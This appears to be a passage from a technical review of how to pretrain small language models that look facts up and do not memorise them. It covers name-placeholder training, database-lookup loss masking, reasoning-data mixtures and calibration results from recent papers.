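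The invented world somewhat understates how well a system without stored facts could perform. Gu and colleagues' search program used a language model to build its index, and that model had no stored facts about the invented names either. A real system could use a large model with many stored facts to build the index once, then use a small model to answer questions. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about models below 20 billion parameters, which have fewer stored facts to lose.

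Even so, the result is a good argument against removing every name. A small set of widely connected facts, such as which country a large city is in and what famous people are famous for, would help the model write better queries. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to keep that set small. It predicts that when a model's memory capacity is fixed, adding more independent facts lets it answer a wider range of questions but makes its memory of each fact less accurate.

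### How much reasoning fits in 3 billion parameters

The case for removing facts assumes that facts take up room that reasoning needs. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues at Sina Weibo (2026) test how much reasoning a small model can hold. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, and changed only its later training.

The researchers had stronger models write several solutions to each maths, coding and science problem, and kept the ones that passed checks. They trained their model on the whole set, then on a hard subset containing solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three-quarters of the time. Then they applied reinforcement learning to maths, code and science in turn, and merged the results by training the model on its own best solutions.

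The finished model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American school maths contest, compared with 94.2 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 80.2, compared with 80.8 for DeepSeek. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at problems from recent LeetCode programming contests. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 70.2, compared with 82.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Sampling 32 solutions per question and having the model check their main claims raised this score only to 72.9.

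Xu and colleagues derive their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis from this pattern. They argue that some abilities are "parameter-dense" and others are "parameter-expansive". Checkable reasoning is parameter-dense because it reuses a limited set of operations, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors, which compress into a small core. World knowledge is parameter-expansive because it covers a huge number of separate facts, concepts and unusual situations, which take more parameters however good the training is.

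The compression half of the hypothesis is well supported, at least for maths and code. This experiment gives weaker support for the coverage half, because GPQA-Diamond mixes science knowledge with hard reasoning, and size doesn't explain the scores very well. In the same comparison, gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5 with nearly seven times as many parameters as the experiment's model, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2 with only a billion more than that model. Bojie Li's finding that newer models recall hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size is better evidence for the coverage half.

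*VibeThinker-3B* also weakens the case for removing facts from the corpus to make room for reasoning. Its base model had ordinary pretraining, facts included, yet the finished model matched one 200 times larger on contest maths. Either facts take up less useful space in a 3-billion-parameter model than proponents assume, or removing them would have improved its reasoning further, which nobody has tested on this model. The stronger reasons for leaving out long-tail facts are that small models learn them badly and that retrieved text is easier to update.

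Stored facts can help a model reason about other facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models could answer factual questions that they almost never got right with it off, and most of the gain came from first recalling related facts. A model that hasn't stored those facts can't recall them, so it will depend more heavily on its search program for such questions.

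### Selecting and writing the text

Microsoft's Phi project relied on a carefully chosen corpus before this hypothesis had a name. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, on only about 7 billion tokens. They had GPT-4 label a sample of code by how much it would teach a student, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to filter a much larger collection. They also had GPT-3.5 write about a billion tokens of textbook-style lessons.

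"Textbooks Are All You Need" reports a controlled comparison using a model of 350 million parameters. The model solved about 12% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python test, after training on unfiltered code, almost 18% after training on filtered code, and 20% after training on filtered code plus synthetic textbooks. The filtered runs also used far fewer tokens. This was strong evidence for choosing instructive text, though the filter mostly removed unhelpful code, not facts.

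*Phi-3 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024) explicitly describes dropping facts from a small model's training data. Its example is the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, which might be good training data for a very large model but takes up space that a small one needs for reasoning. The 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3-mini scored about 69% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, close to GPT-3.5's 71%. On TriviaQA it scored 64%, far behind GPT-3.5's 86%. Abdin and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA gap to the model's limited capacity and suggest adding a search engine.

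This is essentially the cognitive core, described a year before Karpathy's post. The design decision was sensible, and phi-3-mini's good reasoning scores are consistent with it. But the report doesn't show that the decision caused those scores, because Abdin and colleagues did not train a second phi-3-mini on the same text with the football results left in.

Pleias, a French AI company, went further in *SYNTH* (2025), an open corpus made entirely of generated text. It starts from more than 50,000 Wikipedia articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. Language models rewrote these as questions, answers and reasoning traces, along with exercises in tasks such as arithmetic and answering from supplied passages. Pleias trained two models on the corpus, Baguettotron with 321 million parameters and Monad with 56 million, both well below the 1 to 3 billion considered here.

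SYNTH repeats a limited set of common facts many times in many forms and leaves out most rare facts. Some experimental evidence supports concentrating on a few facts in this way. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that the amount models learned from the biographies did not always rise smoothly with the biographies' share of the text or with model size. It could jump abruptly at a threshold. A small model may therefore learn almost none of the curated facts if they appear only sparsely in its training text, so a developer who wants it to know some common facts has to supply enough text about each one.

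Only a few published ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, vary the mixture at this scale. The clearest is in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese models. The developers trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and settings, each on about 46 billion tokens. They trained the first on educational web pages, the second on synthetic text, the third on an equal mix of the two, and the fourth on non-educational web pages. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the mixed model scored 34.4%, compared with 32.8% for educational pages alone, 32.6% for synthetic text alone and 25.6% for non-educational pages. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the mixed model scored 46.0% and the non-educational one 38.3%.

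Choosing better pages had a large effect, and the similar results for educational and synthetic text suggest that what the text teaches matters more than whether a person or a program wrote it. But educational pages contain plenty of facts, so the comparison gives some support for including good explanations and little evidence about whether facts such as names and dates were necessary.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Puro-2B* how a small laboratory can choose its own mixture of training text. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens for less than $6,900 of computing. To pick the sources, they trained copies of an existing 0.6-billion-parameter model further on different candidate sources and compared the copies on 15 tests of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge. In the final recipe, maths rose from 7% of the tokens in the first phase of training to 18% in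 the second, while general English text fell from 73% to 59%.

Luo and colleagues also tested the order of the text, using the same second-phase data each time. Putting the pages with the highest ratings in their source collections last raised the average score on the 15 tests to 57.17, from 55.99 with a random order. Changing the training schedule and then averaging several late versions of the model raised it to 57.81. They warn that some test questions may have leaked into the later text, which would account for part of the gain. Even if the whole gain is real, order mattered much less than the choice of pages did for the Portuguese models.

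Their selection method is more useful to a builder than their mixture, but it needs one change. An average that includes knowledge tests will favour fact-heavy sources, even though this kind of model is meant to look facts up. A builder should replace the closed-book questions with open-book ones, so that sources are chosen for teaching the model to use a passage. Running these tests on the builder's own data is worthwhile because results from larger models may not carry over. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a family of small models from the company Hugging Face, warns that small models are more sensitive to noise in their training data. The developers compared English web collections by training a separate model on 350 billion tokens from each.

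### Adding reasoning and tool use early

Developers usually teach reasoning in fine-tuning, as Xu and colleagues did. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting in pretraining works better. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The baseline trained only on general text, including maths and code. For the other three models, 20% of the tokens were reasoning data, taken from a large, varied collection of uneven quality, a small collection of careful, detailed solutions, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning.

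Straight after pretraining, the model with the large, varied collection led the baseline by 28.4% on maths and 9% on code. Fine-tuning did not let the baseline catch up. By the end of reinforcement learning, the models that had started early were 19% ahead on the hardest tests. Varied data helped most in pretraining and high-quality data helped most in fine-tuning, where adding large amounts of mixed-quality data lowered maths scores by 5% on average.

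The experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning text, far more than the baseline got from fine-tuning on 4.8 million examples. It may be fairer to conclude that a model needs a great deal of reasoning text, and that only pretraining has room for so much. The models were also bigger than the ones considered here, though it seems unlikely that a smaller model would need less training on reasoning.

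For grounded question answering, the evidence favours including a little question-and-answer data in pretraining and then fine-tuning. Li, Zeller and colleagues mixed a small share of such data into the last part of pretraining, and reported that without it neither the filtered model nor its baseline could later become a coherent chat model. Savkin and colleagues showed with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that fine-tuning can teach an ordinary small model to follow the passage it is given. Gu and colleagues' scores when the right documents were supplied suggest that memorising fewer facts may even make this easier.

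A model can learn when to search only from tool-use traces that include searches made when memory isn't enough, and the web contains almost no such text. In *Search From the Start*, the source of the Dante example, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore write web searches into the pretraining corpus. Neither *LittleLearner* nor *VibeThinker-3B* provides evidence on whether this is better than teaching tool use after pretraining.

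### Keep, thin out or externalise

The table gives a decision for each kind of training content, for a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The decisions assume the model always has a working search program, so a builder who expects to run it offline should keep more of the common facts.

| Content | Decision | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and word meaning | Keep | Good. Language scores still rise with size in this range (*Towards Fundamental Language Models*). |
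| Everyday knowledge | Keep | Mostly argument. No experiment removes it alone, and a search can't easily replace it. |
| Concepts and procedures | Keep everything the system will need | Strong for school maths. Size, fine-tuning and prompts barely made up for what was missing (Li, Zeller and colleagues). |
| Common facts | Keep a small, well-connected set and repeat it; thin out the rest | Moderate. Remembered names help models search (Gu and colleagues), but only models of 20 billion parameters or more have been through this test. |
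| Long-tail facts | Externalise | Strong that small models rarely learn them (Kandpal and colleagues). Weak that removing them improves reasoning. |
| Reasoning traces | Add in pretraining and again in fine-tuning | Good for fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters (Xu and colleagues). For pretraining, the evidence comes from 8 billion (Akter and colleagues). |
| Grounded question answering | Add late in pretraining and in fine-tuning | Moderate. Fine-tuning works at 1.7 billion parameters (Savkin and colleagues), but the best amount and timing are unknown. |
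| Tool-use traces | Add | Weak for the timing. Models need examples of when to search, but none of the mixture experiments above varied them. |

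## Replacing names with placeholders

A developer can keep long-tail facts out of a small model by replacing the names in its pretraining text with placeholders, without having to find and delete the facts themselves. Nearly every such fact is about something with a name, so the placeholder hides what the fact is about and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text treated this way and compared them with models trained on the same text with its names intact.

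### One sentence from start to finish

Take the sentence "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence in 1265, and Dante later wrote the *Divine Comedy*."

1. A named-entity recogniser, a program trained to find names and label what kind of thing each one refers to, marks two people, a city and a work of art. It also marks 1265 as a date.
2. A second program replaces each name with its type and an identifier. The sentence becomes "PERSON184 was born in GPE861 in 1265, and PERSON037 later wrote WORK052", where GPE stands for a country, state or city. A name keeps its placeholder throughout one document, but the identifiers start afresh in the next.
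3. The model trains on the result in the ordinary way and treats each placeholder as a single token. It can follow PERSON184 down the page, but it learns nothing about Dante.
4. When a user asks where Dante Alighieri was born, the recogniser runs again on the question and on any passage supplied with it. The model receives "Where was PERSON184 born?" and a passage that mentions GPE861.
5. The model answers "GPE861". The program looks this up in its list of replacements and prints "Florence".

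The recogniser hides eleven types of name, including nationalities, organisations, products, laws and languages. It leaves dates, amounts of money, percentages and other numbers in place because Cohen and colleagues suspected that a model needs them to make sense of a text. An example in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they were right. A model correctly described the euro as having risen when its price went from $1.36 to $1.40, but described it as having fallen when placeholders hid the two prices.

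*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) used an earlier form of the method to test reading. It replaced the names in CNN and Daily Mail articles with markers, so that a program had to find an answer in the article instead of guessing it from general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues use some of the same articles but hide the names during pretraining.

### Matched pairs of small models

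Cohen and colleagues trained five pairs of models, with 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. They then repeated the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment on 10 billion and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. The two models in each pair differed only in how names were treated. Models trained so briefly can't do much without fine-tuning, so the team fine-tuned each one separately on the training questions of every benchmark. They also hid the names in the questions used to fine-tune the placeholder models.

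The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair. Scores are percentages, and higher is better except in the two rows marked otherwise.

| Test | Training tokens | Ordinary model | Placeholder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (completing factual statements), closed-book | 2.5 billion | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| LAMA, open-book | 2.5 billion | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| Natural Questions, with five passages found by BM25 | 10 billion | 35.7 | 44.9 |
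| TriviaQA, with five passages found by BM25 | 10 billion | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions, unsupported answers when the model has a search tool (lower is better) | 10 billion | 21.5 | 13.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 10 billion | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) | 10 billion | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| PIQA (how physical objects behave) | 10 billion | 73.7 | 79.2 |
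| Average gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | 10 billion | 11.5 | 8.3 |

The placeholder model remembers almost nothing, as intended, and is better at reading than an otherwise identical ordinary model. Its lead is largest when the evidence is poor. On one test, it scored 92.0 with clean context and the ordinary model scored 91.2. With irrelevant or misleading sentences added, the scores fell to 82.6 and 78.5, respectively.

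Cohen and colleagues also split some results by whether the search had found the right passage. The placeholder model led 89.4 to 86.1 when it had and 62.7 to 54.3 when it hadn't. A model with no stored facts can't name an answer that no passage contains, so most of the 62.7 must come from something else. The most likely source is FEVER, a fact-checking test in which "not enough information" is a possible answer, but they don't say which test they split.

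### Calibration and abstention

A system that looks facts up needs to detect when it hasn't found one. The last row of the table shows calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The team grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. The placeholder model had a smaller average gap at all three training lengths.

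This comparison isn't quite fair, because the team used the probability of an answer's first token as the model's confidence. In the placeholder model, that token is often the whole answer, such as GPE861. The ordinary model may have to start with "Flor", which could begin several names. The two probabilities therefore measure different things, and some of the improvement may come from how the answers are split into tokens.

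The abstention results are more useful to people building these models. On LAMA, the team set a confidence threshold for each 1.7-billion-parameter model and let it decline any question where its confidence fell below that threshold. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, was 63.2% for the placeholder model and 46.7% for the ordinary one. Recall, the share of all questions answered correctly, was 33.9% and 29.5% respectively.

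The team then tried to teach the models to decline to answer. They fine-tuned each model on half of the training questions, tested it on the other half, changed the label of every question it got wrong to "I don't know the answer", and fine-tuned it again. The placeholder model's precision rose to 74.4% and its recall fell to 29.3%, meaning it answered about two questions in five and got about three quarters of those right. The ordinary model reached 51.5% precision and 26.4% recall.

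### What causes the gain

Any damage to the training text might make a model more robust. To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained models on the same corpus with other kinds of damage and gave them Natural Questions with retrieved passages. Hiding random tokens at the same rate as the names raised the score from 35.7 to 36.9, hiding random stretches of text raised it to 37.5, and swapping each name for a random name of the same type raised it to 38.1. Placeholders raised it to 44.9. In a separate comparison, closed-book accuracy was 28.7% with random masking, 34.1% for the ordinary model and 2.9% for the placeholder model.

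So most of the gain is specific to placeholders, but it may not come from having no stored facts. Swapped names should also stop a model from learning true facts, and they produced only a quarter of the improvement. A better control would have given each person one wrong but consistent name throughout a document, which would remove the facts while keeping the text as hard to read as ordinary text.

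The team found further support for this when they continued an ordinary model's pretraining on placeholder text. The model got about three-quarters of the gain in reading and nearly two-thirds of the gain in commonsense reasoning, and its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. If this holds at a larger scale, developers could get most of the benefit while keeping most of the model's recall of facts.

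Placeholders may simply make text easier to read. *Question Answering from Unstructured Text by Retrieval and Comprehension* (2017) found that they helped an earlier kind of reading program, and explained that most names appear too rarely for a program to learn a good internal representation of them, while placeholders appear constantly. The same would apply to a model trained on a few billion tokens. Copying one familiar token is easier than spelling out a rare surname in fragments. Ordinary models become good at copying names with normal amounts of training, so this advantage would probably shrink as training increased.

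The experiment also lacks a control in which an ordinary model receives placeholders only when answering. Other researchers have tried this on larger models, with mixed results. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (*Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, 2025) gave ordinary models a fact to use in a conversation and measured how closely the reply kept to it. Hiding the names raised the score by 3.6 to 5.0 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but by only 0.3 and 1.5 points for two models with 7 billion. When Deußer and colleagues hid the names in RGB, a test of answering from retrieved passages, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 69% to 34%. An ordinary small model might therefore gain little from placeholders or even do worse with them, but the control is needed to tell how much of the improvement depends on special pretraining.

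### Whether reasoning survives

Cohen and colleagues conclude that removing names doesn't harm reasoning and often improves it. Their commonsense results are the best evidence, because many of the questions contain no names. A question about how to show agreement, for example, is the same text for both models, so easier copying can't explain why the placeholder model does better.

Placeholders helped the 3-billion-parameter model at least as much as the 135-million-parameter one, although the smallest models should gain most if facts take up room that reasoning needs. On CommonsenseQA, the gain was about 4.6 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. On PIQA, it was 3.7 and 6.2. Lack of space probably wasn't the limit in any of these models, which had seen very little text. More likely, the placeholder models did better because they spent less of their short training on names and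 more on everything else. Consistent with this, the team reports that a placeholder model needed only 1.4 billion tokens to match the reading scores that an ordinary model reached with 2.5 billion.

The longest run used 20 billion tokens, while Luo and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter model on 70 times as many. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 1-billion-parameter placeholder model averaged 65.8 and its twin 64.4. The published Llama model with the same architecture and full-scale pretraining averaged 68.5 after the same fine-tuning. More text made a bigger difference than hiding the names, and nobody knows whether a placeholder model would keep its lead over its twin after trillions of tokens.

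The tests were also undemanding. Cohen and colleagues supplied context, fine-tuned for each task, and mostly used questions with short answers or a few fixed choices. They didn't test mathematics, programming or long chains of reasoning, which are the abilities people want a cognitive core for.

Ordinary models seem to rely on familiar names when they reason. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions and made ten versions of each text with invented names and altered numbers. They changed the numbers by rule so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, scored 7.8 points lower.

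Only 1% to 3% of the models' errors came from reciting the real answer. Familiar names seem to help in some less direct way, perhaps because a model that knows what the Apollo program was can keep track of its parts more easily. This partly conflicts with the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which the advantage of real names disappeared once the models had the right documents. The two teams used different questions, and Tighidet and colleagues found the largest losses on inferences that involve neither arithmetic nor dates.

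A model trained only on text with placeholders for names may have learned to manage without this help, or it may reason about every subject the way an ordinary model reasons about an unfamiliar one. The commonsense scores favour the first possibility, but they come from models too weak to show the difference.

Replacing names with placeholders poses less risk to a model's language ability. *Learning syntax without semantics* describes tiny models trained on grammatical nonsense that did about as well as ordinary ones on syntax tests but scored at chance on world knowledge. Text with placeholders keeps far more meaning than such nonsense.

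### Writing a search query without names

In the search-tool test, the model can answer, decline or write a query, which a BM25 program runs against Wikipedia. BM25 matches words, and no Wikipedia article contains the word PERSON184, so the system must replace it with "Dante Alighieri" before searching. Cohen and colleagues say they restore names in the model's output, but they don't say whether or how they do this for queries, even in the appendix that describes the tool.

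Names in the question are easy to fix because the program already has the list of replacements. It could do the same for names in passages the model has read, which would allow a second search. But the model can't produce a name it hasn't been shown, so on questions that need several documents, its searches will have the disadvantage that Gu and colleagues measured in their invented world.

Cohen and colleagues leave a similar question open for their other search method, in which a trained model turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and finds the closest matches. They report that retrievers built from placeholder models found the right passage for 75.4% of Natural Questions, compared with 70.6% for retrievers built from ordinary models. If the names were hidden, "Where was PERSON184 born?" would match every biography in the index about equally well. The retriever must have been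 given real names at some point, but they don't say when.

The search-tool scores are also hard to reconcile. On TriviaQA, the placeholder model searched for 49% of the questions and scored 61.7. Even if every search had produced a right answer, the model would have had to answer another 13% of the questions correctly from memory, and it has memorized almost no facts. The figures would be consistent if the score leaves out questions the model declined, but then part of its lead comes from choosing what to answer. "Unsupported" is also undefined. A correct answer that an ordinary model gives from memory may count as unsupported, which would be reasonable for measuring grounding but a poor way to measure accuracy.

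Other figures conflict too. The placeholder model scores 69.2 on CommonsenseQA in an appendix but no more than 48.3 in the main results, and the average abstention scores in the text don't match those in the table beside them. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than any single number because it is consistent across five model sizes and three training lengths.

### What disappears with the names

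Cohen and colleagues match names by spelling alone, so "Dante Alighieri" and "Dante" get different placeholders. If a user asks about "Dante", the question may contain PERSON037 while the passage with the answer contains PERSON184, leaving the model with no reliable way to tell that they are the same man. Hermann and colleagues avoided this with a coreference program, which works out when different words refer to the same thing, but such programs make mistakes. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 of the resulting questions by hand in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. They found that coreference errors had spoiled eight and that another 17 were too ambiguous or hard for a person to answer confidently.

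Using the same placeholder for a person throughout a document matters a good deal. Deußer and colleagues compared ways of hiding names from GPT-4o mini on a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles. The model scored 70% with numbered placeholders, 58% with a bare category label such as "CITY", and 52% with a blank. If one person is given two different numbers, some of the information that numbering preserves is lost.

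A more serious loss is common sense attached to a name. Deußer and colleagues give the example of a school question about solar eclipses. When their program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations, the model, which had answered correctly before, chose the option in which the first location's shadow falls on the second. Cohen and colleagues present a similar case as a success. Asked whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, the ordinary model wrongly answered yes and the placeholder model correctly answered no. But the recogniser had mistaken "microwave" for a product name, so the placeholder model was asked about "a PRODUCT195" and could only have guessed.

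Languages are also on the list of hidden types. If a user asks for a letter in French, the model receives a request for a letter in some numbered language. Restoring the name afterwards doesn't help, because the model needed it to write the letter.

The recogniser also removes the wrong names for a builder who wants a small set of well-connected common facts and no long-tail ones. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it misses about 13% of mentions, and they believe these are mostly rare names. It reliably removes Florence and Italy but may leave in an obscure guild. Leaving more names in at random doesn't solve this. When the team replaced only half of the recognised mentions, closed-book accuracy was 20.9% and most of the gain in reading disappeared.

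One possible fix is to exempt a few thousand names of countries, languages, large cities, famous people and everyday products. The recogniser would leave these names in place in training and in use. The model could then learn that Florence is in Italy, and a request for French would still mention French. Nobody has tested this, and the model could answer from memory about an exempt name when the passage disagrees. The other way to keep common names is to leave all the text visible and change only what the model has to predict, as Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) do in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

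## Replacing facts with database lookups

Zhao and colleagues at Cornell University teach a language model to request specific facts from a database, and do not penalise it for failing to predict them. Common knowledge, such as what it means to be born and that people have birth dates, stays in the weights. They call the result a Limited Memory Language Model (Large Memory Language Model in an earlier version of the paper).

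### One sentence with a lookup in it

Their example is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." They write a fact as an entity and a relation that together point to a value, here (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. Before training starts, an annotator model, a smaller model trained to mark facts, inserts this lookup just ahead of the value:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

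The date now appears twice, first as the database's reply and then as part of the original sentence. The brackets, comma and arrow stand for special markers that the model reads and writes as single tokens. Training then minimises

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. This is the ordinary training penalty with a switch, mₜ, which is 0 for tokens that training ignores and 1 for all others. This is loss masking.

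| Part of the text | mₜ | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | 1 | Ordinary language |
| Marker that opens the lookup | 1 | When to look something up |
| "Napoleon", a separator, "Birth Date" | 1 | What to ask for |
| Marker that requests the value | 1 | When the query is complete |
| "August 15, 1769", as the reply | 0 | Nothing |
| Marker that closes the lookup | 0 | Nothing, because the program adds it |
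| "August 15, 1769", in the sentence | 1 | To copy the reply |

Suppose a model has not memorised the date and can only narrow it to a period of 300 years. That leaves about 110,000 possible days, so the penalty for the date is about 11.6. As with Dante's birth year, an ordinary model can lower this penalty only by storing the fact. The lookup model has no penalty for the reply and almost none for the second copy of the date, because it can copy the date from a few tokens earlier. It still has to write the query, but a model with good English can do that, because "Napoleon" repeats the subject of the sentence and "Birth Date" follows from "born on".

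Masking removes nearly all of the training benefit of learning the date, but only where the annotator has inserted a lookup. If another page mentions "Napoleon's birth in 1769" and the annotator misses it, the model trains on that date in the usual way and can still learn it.

This approach avoids the main difficulty with placeholders. The model has seen the name Napoleon throughout training, so it can put the name in a query.

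### Marking up the corpus and searching the database

The team first had GPT-4o insert lookups into 1,000 documents, though the appendix describes 2,000 passages, half from Wikipedia and half from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension texts. GPT-4o reads a whole passage before it starts writing, so some of its queries relied on details from later in the text. A model that writes from left to right could not produce those queries.

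To remove atypical lookups from GPT-4o's annotations, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the "corrector", on those annotations. They stopped training early so that it learned only what a typical lookup looks like, then discarded the 10% of lookups it predicted least well. They trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the "annotator", on the rest and used it to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

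The resulting database holds 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities. It has 8.5 million different names for relations, so each name occurs about six times on average. One page may use "Birth Date" where another uses "Birthday", so a program that required an exact match would miss many facts in the database.

The program therefore uses fuzzy matching. When the model writes the marker that requests a value, the program pauses it and turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then inserts the value of the closest stored entry if the similarity is at least 0.6 (the maximum is 1), and the word "unknown" if not. The training text contained no failed lookups, so the model has never learned how to continue after "unknown".

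### Results up to 382 million parameters

Zhao and colleagues trained models of 124 to 382 million parameters, each with a matched baseline trained on the same Wikipedia text without lookups. The table shows the results as percentages for the largest pair, with a published 7-billion-parameter model for comparison.

| Test | Baseline | Lookup model | Lookup model, database off | Llama 2, 7 billion |
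|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 34.0 |
| T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 60.5 |
| PopQA, rarest subjects | 22.7 | 50.8 | – | 29.2 |
| Average of five language tasks | 37.7 | 37.8 | – | – |

For FActScore, a model writes biographies, and a checking program splits each one into single claims and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. For T-REx, a model fills in the missing part of a factual statement, such as the profession in "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …".

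The team made the lookup markers more likely in the biography test and forced a lookup at the blank in T-REx. The scores therefore reflect the quality of the model's queries more than whether it searches at the right times.

Turning the database off shows how much the model had memorised anyway. T-REx is a better test of this than FActScore, where the baseline scores only 14.0 and the lookup model has little room to score lower. On T-REx, the lookup model fell 13.5 points below its baseline, so masking did keep facts out of the weights, but it still completed 38.5% of the statements. Some of these are guessable, and others probably come from mentions that the annotator missed. Masking removes fewer facts than placeholders do, since Cohen and colleagues' model scored only 3.9% closed-book on LAMA, the collection that includes T-REx.

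The models' similar scores on language tasks are weak evidence that leaving facts out does no harm. The five tasks are multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge and simple science, and random guessing would score 30.7. Both models score only seven points above that, so the tests can't reveal much damage, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their small scale limits the conclusion. The result also gives no sign that the freed capacity improved language skills.

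The lookup model can still get facts wrong, as its biography of the footballer Ko Itakura shows. Asked about Itakura, the baseline described an album by a Japanese singer. The lookup model used values from the database to correctly describe a defender born in Yokohama on 27 January 1997. It then looked up the manager under whom he became a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", which is not a manager, and the model wrote the name Shinji Ono instead. A reader who can see the lookups can spot this error at once.

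The team also tried leaving some facts in the weights. To rank the facts, they trained a lookup model and an ordinary model briefly and compared their penalties on the words after each lookup. A large gap meant that the ordinary model predicted the fact poorly. The name of the astronomer Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor had a gap of 3.23, while the prefecture that contains Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, had a gap of 0.003, since the district's name includes the answer.

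They then trained models with 176 million parameters to look up different shares of the facts, starting with the hardest. The FActScore was 10.1 with no lookups, 17.2 with lookups for the hardest quarter of facts, 26.1 for the hardest half and 30.6 for all of them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more lookups are better. But looking up the hardest half already brings over three-quarters of the gain, so a builder could keep a basic curriculum of common facts, chosen using the ranking, with a fairly small loss in score.

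The lookup model did better than ordinary retrieval on two benchmarks and worse on a third. At 355 million parameters, it scored 23.9 on FActScore and 52.0 on PopQA, while a GPT-2 model of the same size with four Wikipedia passages in its prompt scored 20.1 and 37.5. On T-REx, GPT-2 with retrieval scored 75.8 and the lookup model 58.7, probably because the test sentences come word for word from Wikipedia and the search finds the exact sentence with the blank filled in. The GPT-2 model is OpenAI's published one, which was trained on different text, so this isn't a matched comparison.

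### Querying without words

Entity–relation pairs work better for birth dates than for explanations, such as why a bridge collapsed. The model also has to write out each query, and a badly worded query can miss the fact. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions by letting any short stretch of text count as a fact and using queries that contain no words.

When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a single marker. By then it has already calculated its hidden state, the list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next token. After "Napoleon was born on", this list reflects both the subject and the kind of information that should follow. The program uses the hidden state as a query to find the nearest entry in an index, then inserts that entry's text and a closing marker. The model then continues writing.

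To prepare the training text, Feldman and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate 60,000 documents, then trained two small models on the result. One, a span tagger, labels each token as the beginning of a fact, the inside of one, or neither. The other, a question generator with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a question and a paraphrased answer for each marked span. The tagger only labels existing text, so it can't invent a fact, whereas a single model that rewrote the whole document might.

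Their instructions to Gemini separate common from specific knowledge according to whether anyone would plausibly search for the fact. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg counts as specific, but the capital of France doesn't. The instructions also forbid questions that use information from later in the document, a problem the corrector had to fix in the earlier system.

The small annotators are less selective than Gemini. On the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, they marked 790 facts, or roughly one for every 16 tokens, while Gemini marked 620. Claude Opus 5 graded the small models' annotations and judged 76% fully correct, and the team also examined several documents by hand. The most common error was marking something that isn't a fact, which teaches the model to search when it doesn't need to.

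### Teaching the hidden state to search

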